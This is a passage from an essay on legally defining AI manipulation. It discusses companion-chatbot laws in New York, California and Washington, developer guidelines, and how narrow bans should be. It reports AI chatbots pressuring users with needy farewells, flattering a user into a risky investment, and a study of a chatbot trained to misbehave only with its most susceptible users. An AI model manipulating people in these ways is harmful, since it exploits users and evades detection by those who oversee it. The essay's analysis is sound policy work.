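The definition easily covers Victor, since the assistant appeals to his vanity to keep him from thinking about the risk. It also seems to cover Ines. The fourteenth request gives her no information that the first didn't, and the company is counting on her to get tired of refusing. But she could reply that she reflected, deliberated and decided that €120 was a fair price for peace. Whether the company respected her capacity to choose then depends on how it treated her, not on how well she chose. This makes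 the definition better than the AI Act at explaining what is wrong with open pressure, but harder for a regulator to apply.

Sunstein also thinks manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and he defends a moral right not to be manipulated. He has been more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban could be vague and forbid too much. In earlier work he suggested starting with particular practices, especially those that take people's money without their real consent. A subscription that takes one click to start and an hour on the phone to cancel would be a natural first target.

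### American rules for companion chatbots

Some American states have passed laws about companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users the company knows to be minors, and the reminders must also suggest taking a break. Both laws require companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

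Reminding someone that a chatbot isn't human can correct a false belief, but it does little about pressure. The participants in the farewell study knew they were talking to an AI, and the needy messages still kept them talking longer. A suggestion to take a break is more useful, though the chatbot may also be asking the user to stay. An early version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

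Washington State's House Bill 2225, from 2026, deals with emotional pressure more directly. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, including excessive praise meant to prolong use and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. It applies even if the minor doesn't believe the chatbot is lonely and isn't significantly harmed. The needy farewells would fit this description well, but the most effective line in the experiment, the promise of "one more thing", fits less well because it relies on curiosity.

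### How scientists and developers use the word

Definitions outside the law serve other purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the scientific evidence for governments, discusses "influence and manipulation" as a form of malicious use, alongside crime and cyberattacks, and covers risks to human autonomy in a separate chapter on systemic risks. The first heading could include both open and hidden influence. But a companion chatbot that learned to keep lonely users from leaving isn't a clear case of malicious use, since nobody may have meant any harm. The report also finds that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments, which matters as much for honest persuasion as for manipulation.

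AI developers need a definition that a model can apply in the middle of a conversation. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tell them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. They list psychological manipulation and the concealment of relevant facts as separate examples, so a model can break this rule without concealing anything. OpenAI also allows general political persuasion but not content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or groups, which is a rule about targeting. The Model Spec doesn't define psychological manipulation precisely enough to settle whether an assistant may keep repeating a request.

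Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is more explicit about weakness. It tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This would rule out flattering Victor into a bad investment, however small the loss. The constitution adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Open nagging would pass that test but might fail the relevance requirement, because annoyance at being asked again isn't a reason to want an annual plan.

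Companies can use broader definitions than legislators can. If an overcautious model declines to give someone a harmless compliment, little is lost and no one is fined. But these documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, though the model doesn't always behave that way, and the company can change them whenever it likes.

### How narrow should a legal definition be?

The best argument for a narrow ban is that people need to know in advance what it forbids. Even philosophers who study manipulation disagree about whether a week of nagging is manipulative, so it would be unfair to fine a company millions of euros for guessing wrong. A broad ban could also discourage good influence. A charity's chatbot might stop describing hungry children vividly, and a health app might stop reminding patients to take their pills. Limiting the ban to cases of significant harm avoids most of these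 problems and gives authorities something to investigate besides the quality of someone's reasoning.

However, the conditions that narrow the ban are hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that point (a) sets a high threshold and that some of its elements are highly subjective. A company has to guess what counts as an "appreciable" impairment, a "material" distortion and a "significant" harm, so its designers can't be sure whether a particular message is allowed.

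A list of forbidden practices, like Washington's, is easier to follow. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) takes a step towards such a list for the AI Act by identifying three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from research in psychology and behavioural economics. But companies can look for techniques that aren't on the list, and a system that optimises its own farewells could find one without anyone trying to evade the law.

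Critics of a narrow definition can also say that it protects people too late. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that misbehaved only with its most susceptible users. If a company's chatbot did the same, an authority might not notice until some of those users had been badly hurt. The AI Act allows action when harm is likely but hasn't happened yet, but proving that harm is likely would require access to the company's tests and conversation logs.

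It seems sensible to keep the heaviest fines for serious harm and to use ordinary consumer law, with lower penalties, for milder and more common tactics. Europe already has roughly this arrangement. It is weakest against open pressure on healthy adults when nothing is for sale, such as a companion chatbot that keeps its users up at night by begging them to stay. A rule requiring chatbots to accept a user's goodbye would cover that case. It would be easy to follow, and no one would have to decide whether the user was deceived, vulnerable or just being polite.
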